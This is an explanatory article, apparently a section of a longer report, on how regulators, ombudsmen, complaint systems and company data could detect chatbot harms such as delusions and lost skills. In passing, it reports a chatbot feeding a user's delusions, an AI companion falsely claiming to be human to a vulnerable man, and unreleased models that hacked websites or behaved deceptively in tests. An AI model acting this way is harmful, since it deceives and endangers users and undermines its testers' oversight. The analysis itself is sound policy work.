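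People affected by a government's AI may not know that it was involved. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026) covers 49 documents on AI governance from 19 American states and examines North Carolina in detail. That state's framework directs agencies to notify people whom the state's AI may affect, but it expressly creates no enforceable right. An agency that fails to notify someone has broken an internal rule that the person can't invoke.

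The AI Act gives some ombudsmen slightly broader powers. National bodies that protect fundamental rights can request documentation about "high-risk" AI systems, including private ones, and Ireland's list of these bodies includes its Ombudsman and its Ombudsman for Children. High-risk systems include those used for recruitment or marking exams. A general chatbot that someone uses to draft briefing notes would not normally qualify.

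### Ombudsmen for private companies

Some industries have ombudsmen with power over private firms. Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service handles customers' disputes with banks, insurers and lenders. A customer complains to the firm first, and the firm usually has eight weeks to answer. If the customer is still unhappy, the service decides what would be fair and reasonable. If the customer accepts the decision, it binds the firm up to a limit of more than £400,000. Customers pay nothing, because the firms fund the service through levies and case fees.

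The service can also alert the regulator to a pattern. In 2008 it asked the financial regulator to examine payment protection insurance, which banks had sold alongside loans, often to people who could never have claimed on it. Firms eventually repaid customers more than £38 billion. Many customers didn't know they had the insurance until news reports and claims companies prompted them to check their old paperwork.

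That makes the scandal a more hopeful precedent for Ines than the Dutch one, since people successfully complained about a harm they hadn't noticed at the time. But their loan statements showed what they had paid. Ines's chat history would show what she had asked for, and possibly how her requests changed over three years, but not how well she could have written the notes herself.

An ombudsman for AI companies would need a law requiring the companies to take part, access to users' conversations, and a standard for how a chatbot should behave. In a case like Owen's, it could then read six weeks of messages and might rule that the company should have noticed that he was barely sleeping and believed in secret codes. It would find it much harder to fault the company in Ines's case, because the chatbot gave her the drafts she asked for.

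### Proposals for an AI ombudsman

The idea of a dedicated AI ombudsman goes back at least to a 2022 white paper from the University of California, Berkeley. According to Nextgov's *Make AI Accountable by Adding Redress Tools, Researchers Say*, the researchers argued that anyone harmed by an AI system should be able to complain to a public body or go to court. An ombudsman would settle disputes and keep a public record of incidents, so that others could follow trends and developers could learn from one another's mistakes. The researchers noted that civil society groups had uncovered most of the harmful systems then known, and wanted those groups to be able to bring cases too.

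In March 2026, Boris Chernyshov, a deputy speaker of Russia's lower house of parliament, wrote to the digital development minister proposing a federal ombudsman for AI. According to www1.ru, the office would hear complaints about decisions made with AI, analyse algorithms' errors and cases of inaccurate information, help settle disputes before they reached court, and advise the government.

Both proposals would give people harmed by a private chatbot somewhere to complain, since they often have no obvious option except a court. The proposals are designed mainly for people who can point to a decision or a mistake. The public record in the Berkeley proposal could reveal a trend that no single complainant had seen, but only among harms that people report.

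An AI ombudsman should also expect many complaints outside its mandate. Complaints to the European Ombudsman rose by 54% in 2025, to 3,490, partly because chatbots had told people that the office existed. The chatbots' advice was often wrong, and 2,249 of the complaints were outside the ombudsman's mandate. In October the ombudsman began sending people who complained by email to an online form that explains what the office can investigate. The share of complaints outside its mandate fell from about 67% to 47%. A new AI ombudsman could use such a form from the start.

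### Complaining to the AI Office

The AI Office started enforcing the AI Act on 2 August 2026 and opened new channels for complaints and tip-offs. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the AI Office supervises systems, such as ChatGPT, made by the same company as their underlying model, and systems built into the largest online platforms. Each country's *market surveillance authority*, which checks AI systems already on sale, handles most of the rest.

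Anyone can use the complaint tool, including consumers and campaign groups with no professional link to the company, according to *Whistleblower tool and Complaints tool for AI Act*, a guide from Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka. The European Commission's *AI Act Complaints Tool* requires complainants to give their names and describe an alleged breach of the AI Act. Owen's wife might argue that the chatbot had manipulated him in a way the Act forbids. Ines would struggle to name a breach, because the Act doesn't prohibit products that make their users less practised.

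The tool also excludes complaints that a company has neglected its duties as the maker of a model, including the duty to assess *systemic risks*, meaning risks of large-scale harm. Only firms that build their own products on the model can make those complaints, according to the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models*. Such firms have little reason to monitor how well their customers think. They also depend on the company they would be reporting, and PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* points out that this company can see the file and the complainant's name. A patients' group with evidence that a model was harming thousands of people could still write to the AI Office, but it could not use either complaint channel to argue that the company had failed to assess the risk.

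A complaint doesn't guarantee a ruling either. Article 85 of the Act, reproduced in *Right to lodge a complaint with a market surveillance authority*, requires authorities to take complaints "into account" in their work.

The European Commission's whistleblower tool may be more useful for gradual harms, because a company could have data on millions of users that no outsider has. An analyst there might notice that people who had used a chatbot for two years were checking its answers much less than before. The *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* lets people with a professional connection to an AI company report it anonymously and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox. Since 2 August 2026, EU law has protected people from retaliation for reporting breaches of the AI Act, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act*.

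In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, released unpublished internal research in which some teenage girls said that Instagram made them feel worse about their bodies. But a whistleblower can only reveal what a company has already measured, so an AI company's employees could not leak similar evidence that users are losing skills unless the company had looked for it.

### Complaints to the Federal Trade Commission

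In the United States, people can complain about a chatbot to the FTC, which stores complaints in its Consumer Sentinel database and shares them with law enforcement agencies. FedScoop's *Consumer complaints to FTC on AI tools* reports that a records request produced roughly 200 complaints about major AI companies. Many were about ordinary consumer problems, such as a $100-a-month subscription that kept cutting the customer off. The FTC uses complaints to choose what to investigate and to warn the public about trends, but it doesn't reply to each one.

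Some complaints describe possible cognitive harms. Gizmodo's *'This Was Trauma by Simulation'* draws on complaints from a separate records request, including accounts of delusions. One person in FedScoop's collection reported shaking and being unable to eat after OpenAI withdrew the model GPT-4o, and wrote that a psychiatrist had to adjust their medication. Neither FedScoop nor the FTC had verified these accounts.

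Acute harms can also distort the complaint. One user in FedScoop's *Responsive Complaints* (2025) accused ChatGPT of making "four escalating waves" of threats against them, including pictures of a noose and an electric chair. The complaint alone doesn't show whether the chatbot malfunctioned badly, the user was unwell, or both. A person with a delusion is likely to report the persecution they believe in, not the delusion, so an official who searched the database for "psychosis" would miss their complaint.

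There are far fewer complaints than people who might have something to report. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users showed signs of psychosis or mania, which is about 560,000 people. If one in a hundred of them were an American harmed by the chatbot, that would be 5,600 people, compared with about 200 complaints of every kind about several companies.

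### Incident databases

Incident databases don't depend on people finding the right form. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes two of the best known. The AI Incident Database has more than 1,600 reports, which volunteers submit from news, industry and academic sources. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor has more than 17,000 entries, which language models compile from international news.

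In July 2026, the OECD's monitor added an entry titled *Concerns Over Generative AI's Impact on Human Cognitive Skills*. It was prompted by news coverage of research suggesting that tools such as ChatGPT and Claude could weaken memory, decision-making and critical thinking over time. The monitor separates *incidents*, in which AI has led to harm, from *hazards*, in which it plausibly could. Its software classed this entry as a hazard, on the grounds that the coverage did not describe "any actual harm or incident" and that the study it discussed was still under peer review.

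The label was reasonable given the evidence in that article, but it shouldn't reassure anyone, because the software was classifying a news story and couldn't check whether people's skills had declined. The OECD's definition of an incident includes a "circumstance or series of events", so a proven decline across a population could qualify. But the monitor would add a gradual harm like this only after researchers had found it and journalists had written about it, by which time a regulator could read the research directly.

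Social media may give earlier warning. Rowe and colleagues, several of whom work at Google, used a language model to search 5.7 million Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026 and identified 575,000 about harms from AI. About 14% of these, roughly 80,000 posts, involved psychological distress, a category that includes addiction, dependency and over-reliance. At least some users evidently notice a change in themselves and post about it, though they may never report it to a government.

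These posts can't be used to estimate how common such harms are. Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male, American and well educated. When the researchers checked a sample, three in ten of the posts the model had selected did not describe an AI harm. People also misjudge their own abilities. A sudden rise in posts about one product would still be a good reason to investigate it.

### Reports of side effects

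Doctors have reported suspected side effects of medicines to regulators since the 1960s, and some researchers want a similar system for AI. *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2026) begins with a 60-year-old man who wanted to cut chloride out of his diet and, after consulting ChatGPT, replaced table salt with sodium bromide. He ended up in hospital with paranoia and hallucinations from bromide poisoning. His doctors didn't learn that he had used ChatGPT until days into his treatment, and they never saw the conversation. If a prescribed drug had caused the same symptoms, they would have known what he had taken and where to report it.

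Side-effect reports are useful mainly in large numbers. Analysts look for products that attract an unusually large share of reports about one problem, and a common measure is the *reporting odds ratio* (ROR):

ROR = (a / b) / (c / d)

Here a is the number of reports linking the product to the problem, and b is the number of reports about the product and any other problem. The values c and d are the same counts for all other products. In an invented database of 10,000 reports about chatbots, the counts might be:

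| | Reports of delusions | Reports of other problems |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot X | 40 | 960 |
| All other chatbots | 90 | 8,910 |

The ROR is (40 / 960) / (90 / 8,910), or about 4.1. To allow for chance, analysts calculate the standard error of the ratio's natural logarithm, which is √(1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d), or about 0.19 here. The 95% confidence interval is therefore 2.8 to 6.0. Because the whole interval is above 1, the result counts as a *signal*, and someone should read the 40 reports about Chatbot X closely.

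A signal does not prove that the product caused the harm. If a news story tripled the number of people who reported delusions after using Chatbot X, the ROR would rise to about 12 even if the delusions were no more frequent than before. The ROR also compares products only with one another. If every chatbot caused delusions equally often, the ROR would be close to 1 and there would be no signal, however common the delusions were.

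Most side effects never enter these databases. Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir reviewed 37 studies in 2006 and found that, in the median study, 94% of side effects went unreported. The studies covered medicines, for which doctors know the reporting system exists and are trained to use it.

Voluntary reports work best when the harm is rare and striking. In 1961, doctors in Germany and Australia linked the drug thalidomide to babies born with severely shortened limbs, which were so unusual that a cluster of cases stood out. The painkiller rofecoxib, sold as Vioxx, was much harder to catch because it raised the risk of heart attacks, which many older people have anyway. Its maker withdrew it in 2004 after a randomised trial showed the risk. Delusions about secret codes in a warehouse are more like the limb malformations, but a gradual loss of reasoning skill is easy to miss, like the heart attacks,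 because people have many other reasons to find their work harder than it used to be. Regulators need trials or active surveillance to detect harms of that kind.

DeVerna and colleagues recommend giving users a right to obtain their own health conversations with an AI, and collecting and investigating harmful exchanges as regulators do with drug side effects. They also want companies to disclose the exchanges they flag internally, but warn that a company reporting on itself decides what counts as harm. American makers of medical devices must already report deaths and serious injuries that their products may have caused. That duty rarely applies to general chatbots, because companies sell them as consumer services. According to GAO's *AI Chatbots and Mental Health*, the FDA had not authorised any chatbot for mental health care by November 2026, although nearly a fifth of Americans aged 12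 to 21 had used one for mental health advice in 2025.

### The chance that anyone reports a harm

Before a harm appears in any of these systems, someone has to notice it, blame the AI, know where to complain and do so. The chance of a report is the product of the chances of each step, given the steps before it. The figures below are invented but plausible.

| Step | Acute harm | Gradual harm |
|---|---|---|
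| Someone notices the harm | 0.9 | 0.05 |
| They blame the AI | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| They know where to complain | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| They file a complaint | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| **Chance of a report** | **0.0126** | **0.00004** |

About one acute harm in 80 leads to a report, compared with one gradual harm in 25,000, so an acute harm is about 300 times more likely to be reported. If chatbots caused 1,000 acute harms and a million gradual ones, a regulator would receive about 13 reports of acute harm and 40 of gradual harm. An official reading them might conclude that gradual harms were about three times as common as acute ones, when they were a thousand times as common.

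Publicity wouldn't correct this imbalance. A campaign that raised the share of people who know where to complain from 20% to 80% would quadruple both kinds of report and leave the ratio unchanged. The biggest difference is that people are 18 times as likely to notice the acute harm. They could notice more of the gradual harms if they regularly tested themselves without AI, but few will do that unless someone organises it.

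The regulator would also receive mistaken reports. Suppose another 100 million people use chatbots without losing any skill, and one in 10,000 of them blames a chatbot for ordinary forgetfulness and complains. The regulator would get 10,000 mistaken reports along with the 40 genuine ones, and it couldn't tell them apart without testing the people who sent them. With acute harms, it could at least ask for medical notes and the conversation.

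### What complaints are good for

Complaints are often the quickest way to learn about an unexpected harm. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, users wrote to the FTC about their distress within weeks, before any national survey could have added a question about it. Rowe and colleagues found similar bursts of grief on Reddit when companies discontinued or changed AI companions.

A single complaint can also show how a harm happened. If Owen's wife attached his messages, an investigator could see when he first mentioned the codes, how the chatbot replied, and whether it ever suggested that he sleep or talk to someone. Engineers could then send the same messages to the current version and check whether it still responds that way. A survey of 10,000 people can't provide this detail. A regulator can ask the company to fix a dangerous design fault without knowing how common it is.

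Public bodies could learn more from complaints if they asked for the product, the dates, any change in sleep or medication, and a copy of the conversation. They should invite relatives to complain, because people in Owen's state often can't see that anything is wrong. They could also ask for permission to contact the complainant again in six months, to help establish whether the harm had lasted. Companies also receive complaints, which a regulator may be able to demand. A shared format would make the two sets easier to combine.

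Once a complaint has told a public body about a problem, the body can be questioned about its response. If Owen's wife reports the chatbot to the AI Office and hears nothing for a year, she can complain to the European Ombudsman, who can ask to see how the office handled her report.

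## Getting data from AI companies

If Owen's wife complained, she could attach whatever messages she found on his phone. The company has every message that he and its other users sent, with the times. These logs record exposure better than any survey can. Ines's logs would show how her requests changed over three years, which a survey question about how often she used the chatbot would miss.

But the logs don't show how well she works without the chatbot. On the morning the service failed, the company received no data from her. An analyst might notice that she had stopped correcting the chatbot's drafts, but she may have stopped because the drafts had improved.

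Logs also leave out most of what happens away from the chat. Owen's would show messages at four in the morning, which could suggest that he wasn't sleeping, but they wouldn't include his diagnosis or medical history. If he stopped writing, they wouldn't show whether he had recovered, gone into hospital or switched to another company's chatbot. Each company sees only the use of its own product, and it can't easily recognise a returning visitor who has no account.

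### The FTC's order to seven companies

In September 2025, the FTC issued 6(b) orders to Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and X.AI. The FTC was particularly interested in how chatbots that act as companions affect children and teenagers. Anthropic and Microsoft did not receive orders.

The FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* (2025) gave each company 45 days to file a sworn report, mostly about the period since January 2022. Its definition of an AI companion covers any generative AI program that can simulate human-like communication by, for example, offering emotional support or professional advice. That includes general chatbots, so the study could cover the kind Ines uses, although the FTC presented it as being about children and companionship.

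| Items | What each company must provide | What the FTC could learn |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | Monthly numbers of users, and the median, 75th and 95th percentiles of sessions per day, minutes per session and minutes per day and month, by age group | How much the heaviest users use the product, and whether that is growing |
| 12 | Standards and assessments of negative impacts before the first release and each major update, with the job title of whoever approved it | Which harms the company looked for, and how it chose them |
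| 13 and 14 | Monitoring after release, and every remedy the company considered, with test results and reasons for rejecting it | Whether the company found a harm and what it did next |
| 17 | Monthly numbers of complaints by topic, the complaints themselves without identifying details, and concerns raised by staff | Problems that users or employees had already noticed |
| 18 to 21 | How the company measures users' behaviour, and research on negative impacts or on time spent with the product | Any evidence that a feature harms users or keeps them talking |

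The percentiles are more useful than an average. Suppose that over two years the median user's time on a product stays at ten minutes a day, while the 95th percentile rises from two hours to four. One user in twenty now spends at least four hours a day on it.

Because companies report each month separately, though, the FTC can't tell whether the heaviest users are the same people from month to month. Minutes are also a poor measure of how much thinking someone hands over. In her first year, Ines might have spent an hour working through her own draft with the AI. If she later spent ten minutes getting a finished note from it, her recorded use would have fallen as her reliance grew.

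The order divides young users into children under 13, teenagers and adults aged 18 to 24, but puts everyone aged 25 or over in one group, so the figures would combine 26-year-olds with 80-year-olds. In February 2026, US senators Scott and Gillibrand asked the FTC to look at older people who may be at particular risk. Their letter, *Scott Gillibrand Letter to FTC re AI Chatbots* (2026), describes a man whose ability to focus had declined after a stroke. An AI companion repeatedly told him it was a real person and gave him a fake address where they could meet.

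The FTC defined "negative impact" as "any actual or potential adverse effect" related at least partly to a chatbot's answers, design or use, including excessive use. Loss of skill and delusions both fit this definition. The company must disclose what it knows even if no one has proved that the chatbot caused the harm.

Even with a broad definition, the order requires companies to report only information they already have, not to run new tests. A company that has never checked whether its users can still write without help can truthfully report that it has no results. But it would have to explain how it chose which impacts to monitor, so the FTC could at least learn that it hadn't checked.

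The most valuable material may be the companies' *A/B tests*, in which a company shows different versions of a product to randomly chosen users. The order's definition of research includes them. Random assignment avoids the self-selection that weakens surveys. If a company had compared a chatbot that ends each answer with a question to one that doesn't, the results could show whether the questions made people stay longer. They could show an effect on skill only if the company had also tested how well the users did without AI.

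By early December 2026, the FTC had published no findings from the study. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson told the news service MLex (2026) in June that the companies were cooperating and data was arriving. He expected to release the report "sometime next year". He said a 6(b) study usually takes about five years, and that the FTC had chosen few firms so that it could publish the report before the industry changed completely. He also wanted to understand the market before bringing enforcement cases, so the FTC may act on cognitive harms later, though perhaps with better evidence.

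In October 2026 the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, which it uses to gather evidence for a possible lawsuit. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that each demand runs to more than 50 pages and covers security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. The demands followed incidents in which unreleased models hacked websites or behaved deceptively in tests, so the documents may contain little about users' thinking. But the FTC can now compel documents from Anthropic, which it left out of the 6(b) study.

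### ChatGPT and the Digital Services Act

The DSA applies its strictest rules to online services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission put ChatGPT in this group as a "very large online search engine". OpenAI had declared its own count of 159.1 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search features. That count has since risen to 185.6 million for the six months to 30 September, according to OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*.

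Bruns (2026) notes in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* that the DSA has no separate category for very large AI services. A Commission source quoted in Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a Very Large Online Platform* reasoned that ChatGPT is like a search engine because it can direct people to a website. The source added that the conclusion would have been different if ChatGPT had been part of a social network, as Grok is.

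The label matters because many ChatGPT conversations never involve a web search. Owen could have discussed delivery codes for six weeks without triggering a search, and Ines supplies her own documents. If the strictest rules cover only the search features, OpenAI might not have to examine conversations like theirs.

A narrow reading has some precedent. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) points out that the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network and not its messaging service. The Commission designated WhatsApp on the basis of Channels, a feature for broadcasting to followers, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026). In both cases, private conversations are easy to separate from the designated feature.

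Vermeulen and Lemoine see a case for a broader reading. The designation doesn't appear to separate ChatGPT's functions, and the DSA requires a company to assess risks from its service and "related systems", which could include the chat function. In *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* (2026), the European Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" and claims the power to investigate any related system. The broader reading also fits the product better, since a user can move from a search-based answer to an ordinary chat within one conversation. But the Commission has not yet had to defend this reading against a company that refuses to cooperate.

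OpenAI must comply within four months of notification, which means by January 2027 according to the Commission and by the end of December according to PPC Land. It must then assess risks every year, including risks to users' mental well-being, submit to independent audits and give approved researchers access to data. It must also assess risks before launching any feature likely to have a critical effect on them, according to the law firm Slaughter and May (2026). A company can answer a 6(b) order by saying that it has never studied a harm. OpenAI, by contrast, will have a duty to look for risks, though it will still be the first to choose what to measure.

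### How outside researchers can get data

A *vetted researcher* is an outside researcher approved under the DSA to receive a large service's internal data. The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025) lists the conditions. Applicants must belong to a research institution, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and be able to keep the data secure. They may request only the data they need to study a risk the DSA covers, or a company's response to one, and they must make their results free to the public.

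Suppose a team at a Dutch university wants to know whether people who rely on ChatGPT for writing get worse at it. The procedure would go roughly as follows:

1. The team checks OpenAI's *data catalogue*, a list of available data that large services should publish. It can also ask for data that isn't on the list.
2. It applies through an online portal, either to the Dutch authority or directly to Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish media regulator. OpenAI's EU company is in Ireland, so the Irish regulator decides, as Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access* explains.
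3. Within 80 working days, or about 16 weeks, the Irish regulator sends OpenAI a formal request for the data or tells the team why it can't. It may extend the deadline.
4. OpenAI provides the data or asks the regulator to amend the request, for example because the data doesn't exist. The two sides can try mediation, but the regulator makes the decision.
5. The team receives the data or analyses it in a secure computer system from which it can't take copies.

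An application filed in early January 2027 might therefore lead to a request in late April, and to data later. The procedure has little track record. *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (European Commission, 2026) reports that national authorities had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, nearly seven months after applications opened, and were still assessing them. Most of the applications concerned social media. PPC Land reports that Germany's authority had received eight applications by the end of 2025, and that the applicants withdrew six of them. At least one project has got further, as Vermeulen and Lemoine report that the campaign group AlgorithmWatch is using its access to investigate whether Google's AI summaries draw readers away from news sites.

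Researchers and companies may also disagree about what counts as data. *Regulating a floating signifier* (Annabell, 2026) argues that the DSA never defines "data", and that companies take advantage of this by offering predefined datasets that are aggregated and anonymised. Such datasets might show that requests for finished drafts had doubled across the EU, but not whether individual users had moved from corrections to finished drafts, as Ines did, or new users had asked for drafts from the beginning.

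To measure skill, the Dutch team would also have to test volunteers without AI and, with their consent, link their scores to their ChatGPT records. This design should be possible, because the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency wants researchers to be able to combine a company's data with data from elsewhere. Volunteers could also use their rights under EU data-protection law to request their own records and pass them to the team. That would avoid the application, but the team would get records only from volunteers willing to request them.

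The DSA has a faster route, which doesn't require vetting, for data that is already public. It is useful for studying posts on a social network, but people's conversations with ChatGPT are normally private.

### The AI Office and California

The AI Office can request documents from companies that make general-purpose AI models. It can also interview their staff during investigations, according to *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026). Interviews could be especially useful for gradual harms, because documents may not explain why a company never studied something. An investigator could ask an analyst whether anyone had proposed testing users without AI, and who had rejected the idea. But the office also has to deal with other dangers, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

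SB 243, a California law passed in 2025, requires companies that run companion chatbots to report to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention every year from July 2027. The reports cover only suicide risk. Companies must state how many times they referred users to a crisis service in the previous calendar year and describe how they detect and respond to suicidal thoughts. The office will publish the data, which must not identify anyone.

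A referral count is hard to interpret. It could double because twice as many users were in danger, because the company had twice as many users, or because its software had become better at recognising distress. The law limits the report to the referral count and the company's protocols, so it won't include the number of users needed to calculate a rate. The count would include a case like Owen's only if he also seemed suicidal, and would never include one like Ines's.

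SB 243 also lets individuals sue companies directly (Mills, 2026, *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules*). Courts can order a company to hand over internal documents, so a lawsuit over one person's injury might reveal research that concerns millions of users. What becomes public depends on who sues, what the judge allows and whether the parties settle first.

### What companies publish voluntarily

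The 0.07% estimate for psychosis and mania comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which also gives figures for two other problems. The news site Platformer converted all three percentages into numbers of people.

| Sign | Share of weekly users | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
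| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

One person can show several signs, so adding the rows would overstate the total. The weekly figures also don't measure how many people show such signs over a year. For psychosis or mania, the yearly number is somewhere between 560,000, if the same people showed signs every week, and about 29 million, if they were different people each week. OpenAI could narrow this range by following accounts over time.

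OpenAI also reported that an update to its GPT-5 model had made unwanted responses in such conversations much rarer. On more than 1,000 difficult test conversations about mental health, the updated model met the company's standards 92% of the time, up from 27% for the previous version. These results are useful evidence about the chatbot's behaviour, but they don't show what happened to users, since OpenAI did not report whether people who received better answers recovered sooner.

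Even the standard for a good answer is uncertain, since clinicians who rated the same responses agreed between 71% and 77% of the time. The 0.07% depends on clinicians' judgement that a user showed signs of psychosis, and OpenAI gave no comparable figure for how often they agreed on that.

*Who's in Charge?*, a paper by Anthropic researchers and their colleagues, analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude for "disempowerment potential", meaning a risk that the conversation would distort users' view of reality or lead them to judge or act against their own values. Fewer than one conversation in a thousand had severe potential, but the rate was substantially higher when people discussed personal matters such as relationships. In some cases, Claude wrote an entire personal message that the user apparently sent word for word.

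A rate per conversation can make a problem look rarer than it is for users. If every conversation had a one-in-a-thousand chance of severe potential, someone who had 500 conversations in a year would have a 39% chance of at least one such conversation. The figure for a typical user is probably lower, because these conversations are likely to cluster among a minority of people.

The study also found that disempowerment potential had become more common over time, possibly because the model had changed, people had started to confide in it more, or different people were using it. Users gave higher ratings to conversations with more disempowerment potential. A company that treated approval as a sign of safety could therefore make the problem worse, and complaints would be unlikely to reveal it.

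OpenAI and Anthropic both measured what people typed and how the chatbot replied. A conversation can reveal a delusion as it happens, but these studies can't show whether the delusion lasted or whether users' judgement was worse by the time they closed the app.

### How a classifier counts users

No company could have psychiatrists read hundreds of millions of conversations, so estimates like these depend on a *classifier*, a program that sorts conversations into categories. The company writes a definition of a category, such as possible psychosis, with examples. Experts label a sample of conversations, and engineers train or instruct a model to reproduce those labels. The engineers test the model on labelled conversations it hasn't seen, then run it on a large sample of real use and count the users whose conversations it flags.

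How far to trust the count depends on three numbers. *Prevalence* is the share of a population that has a condition at a given time. *Sensitivity* is the share of true cases that the classifier flags, and *specificity* is the share of everyone else that it correctly leaves alone. The share of flagged users who are true cases is:

share = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

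Among a million users with a prevalence of 0.1%, 1,000 are true cases. With 90% sensitivity, the classifier flags 900 of them and misses 100. With 99.9% specificity, it also flags 0.1% of the other 999,000 users, or 999 people. Only 900 of the 1,899 flagged users, about 47%, are true cases.

People without the condition outnumber the true cases by 999 to one, so even a tiny error rate among them produces many false alarms. The table shows how much the results depend on specificity when prevalence and sensitivity stay the same.

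| Specificity | True cases flagged | False alarms | Flagged users who are true cases | Apparent prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 900 | 9,990 | 8% | 1.09% |
| 99.9% | 900 | 999 | 47% | 0.19% |
| 99.99% | 900 | 100 | 90% | 0.10% |

With 99% specificity, which would be excellent for many tests, OpenAI would overestimate the problem elevenfold. OpenAI says it has to accept some false positives to find a useful share of the true cases, and warns that small differences in measurement can change its estimates considerably. Its post doesn't give the classifier's sensitivity or specificity.

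A company that knows both can correct the estimate:

true prevalence = (apparent prevalence + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example with 99.9% specificity, the corrected figure is (0.001899 + 0.999 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.999 − 1), which equals the true rate of 0.1%. But if the company believes specificity is 99.9% when it is 99.8%, the corrected figure is 0.21%, more than twice the true rate. To measure specificity to within about 0.02 percentage points, experts would have to review around 100,000 users who don't have the condition.

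Checking the users whom the classifier has flagged takes much less work. If experts reviewed 1,000 of them, they could estimate the share of true cases to within about three percentage points. But that wouldn't show how many cases the classifier had missed. In the example, it missed 100 cases among roughly 998,000 unflagged users, so a reviewer would have to read about 10,000 people's conversations to find one.

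Errors can also create a false link between heavy use and illness. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags one harmless message in 10,000, and a company counts anyone with at least one flagged message in a week as psychotic. A healthy person who sends 10 messages that week has a 0.1% chance of being counted, and one who sends 1,000 has a chance of about 9.5%. Heavy users would appear far more likely to be psychotic even if every user were well. A regulator that received only the final figures could mistake this for evidence that heavy use is dangerous.

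Some harms develop too slowly to appear in any single message. Owen's first question about the delivery codes would have looked harmless, and so might most of his later ones. OpenAI has a newer system that summarises earlier safety concerns about self-harm and harm to others, but not delusions in general. In describing that system, OpenAI says that recognising a risk that becomes clear only over time is a "difficult, long-term challenge".

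A classifier could still help track gradual harms if it sorted requests by how much work people handed over to the AI, as the software in a monitoring panel would, and counted how often users challenged a wrong answer. Both behaviours are far more common than psychosis, so false alarms would distort the figures less.

OpenAI warns that its future measurements may not be comparable with past ones because its methods will change. An apparent rise in delusions, for example, might only mean that a company's classifier had become better at finding them. Whenever a company updates its classifier, a regulator could require it to run the old and new versions on the same conversations and publish both results.

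### Confidentiality and privacy

Companies object that sharing internal data would help competitors and reveal how their products work. This concern is reasonable for system prompts and unreleased features, but weaker for figures such as the share of users who show signs of mania. The FTC says it will report confidential commercial information only in aggregated or anonymous form. It will also normally give a company ten days' notice before disclosing a submission marked "confidential". Under the DSA, commercial considerations are a reason to add security conditions to researchers' access, but not an automatic reason to refuse it.

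Users have a stronger objection, since they never agreed to let a government or a university read their conversations. Removing names may not be enough to hide who they are. If Owen's messages mentioned his night shift, his warehouse and his wife's job, a colleague could recognise him even with his name removed.

The FTC's order reduces this risk by requiring mostly statistics and company documents. Companies must remove identifying details from complaints and contact the FTC's lawyers before sending anyone's sensitive health information. They also may not hand over customers' communications beyond what the order specifically requests. Under the DSA, researchers can work inside a secure system run by the company or a third party. A third party's system is preferable if researchers worry that the company will watch how they analyse its data.

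Stronger privacy usually makes results harder to check. *Who's in Charge?* used a privacy-protecting method, which was sensible with 1.5 million conversations, but outsiders can't compare the classifier's labels with what people wrote. One compromise would be to ask a random sample of users to let independent clinicians read their conversations. The clinicians could then publish the classifier's error rates without releasing any messages. People who refused might differ from those who agreed, so the error rates would be somewhat uncertain.

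Measuring a gradual harm over three years requires records that go back three years. The EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026), from the EU's board of data-protection authorities, suggests that collecting less personal data may help reduce the risks that large services create. A company could hold less personal data and still track gradual changes by deleting old messages and keeping only a monthly count of each type of request. But it would have to choose the types in advance, so it could not later look for a harm that nobody had thought of.

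Disclosure rules can also discourage research. After OpenAI published estimates of how many of its users showed signs of psychosis or mania, journalists could report the figures, while companies that had published nothing faced no such headlines. If regulators demand only research that already exists, a cautious lawyer may advise a company not to do any. Regulators could remove this incentive to avoid research by requiring every large chatbot company to measure the same things, with the same definitions and on the same dates.

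## Public audit bodies and independent audits

Someone outside a chatbot company has to check the figures it reports about its users. Legislators often call for an audit, but use the word for three different activities.

| What the auditor examines | Example | Who chooses and pays the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| The government's own AI | A Dutch review of nine government algorithms | The state |
| Whether a regulator does its job | A New York State review of how New York City enforced a law on hiring algorithms | The state |
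| A company, because a law requires it | Yearly audits of the largest online services under the DSA | The company |

### Audits of the government's own AI

The Netherlands Court of Audit, the Dutch state auditor, started examining algorithms early. Its *Understanding algorithms* (2021) called for ministers to scrutinise complex algorithms more closely, and came with an audit framework covering governance, data, privacy, IT security and ethics. Other Dutch audit organisations had wanted to examine algorithms but struggled to start, according to INTOSAI Journal's *Developing an Audit Framework for Algorithms*.

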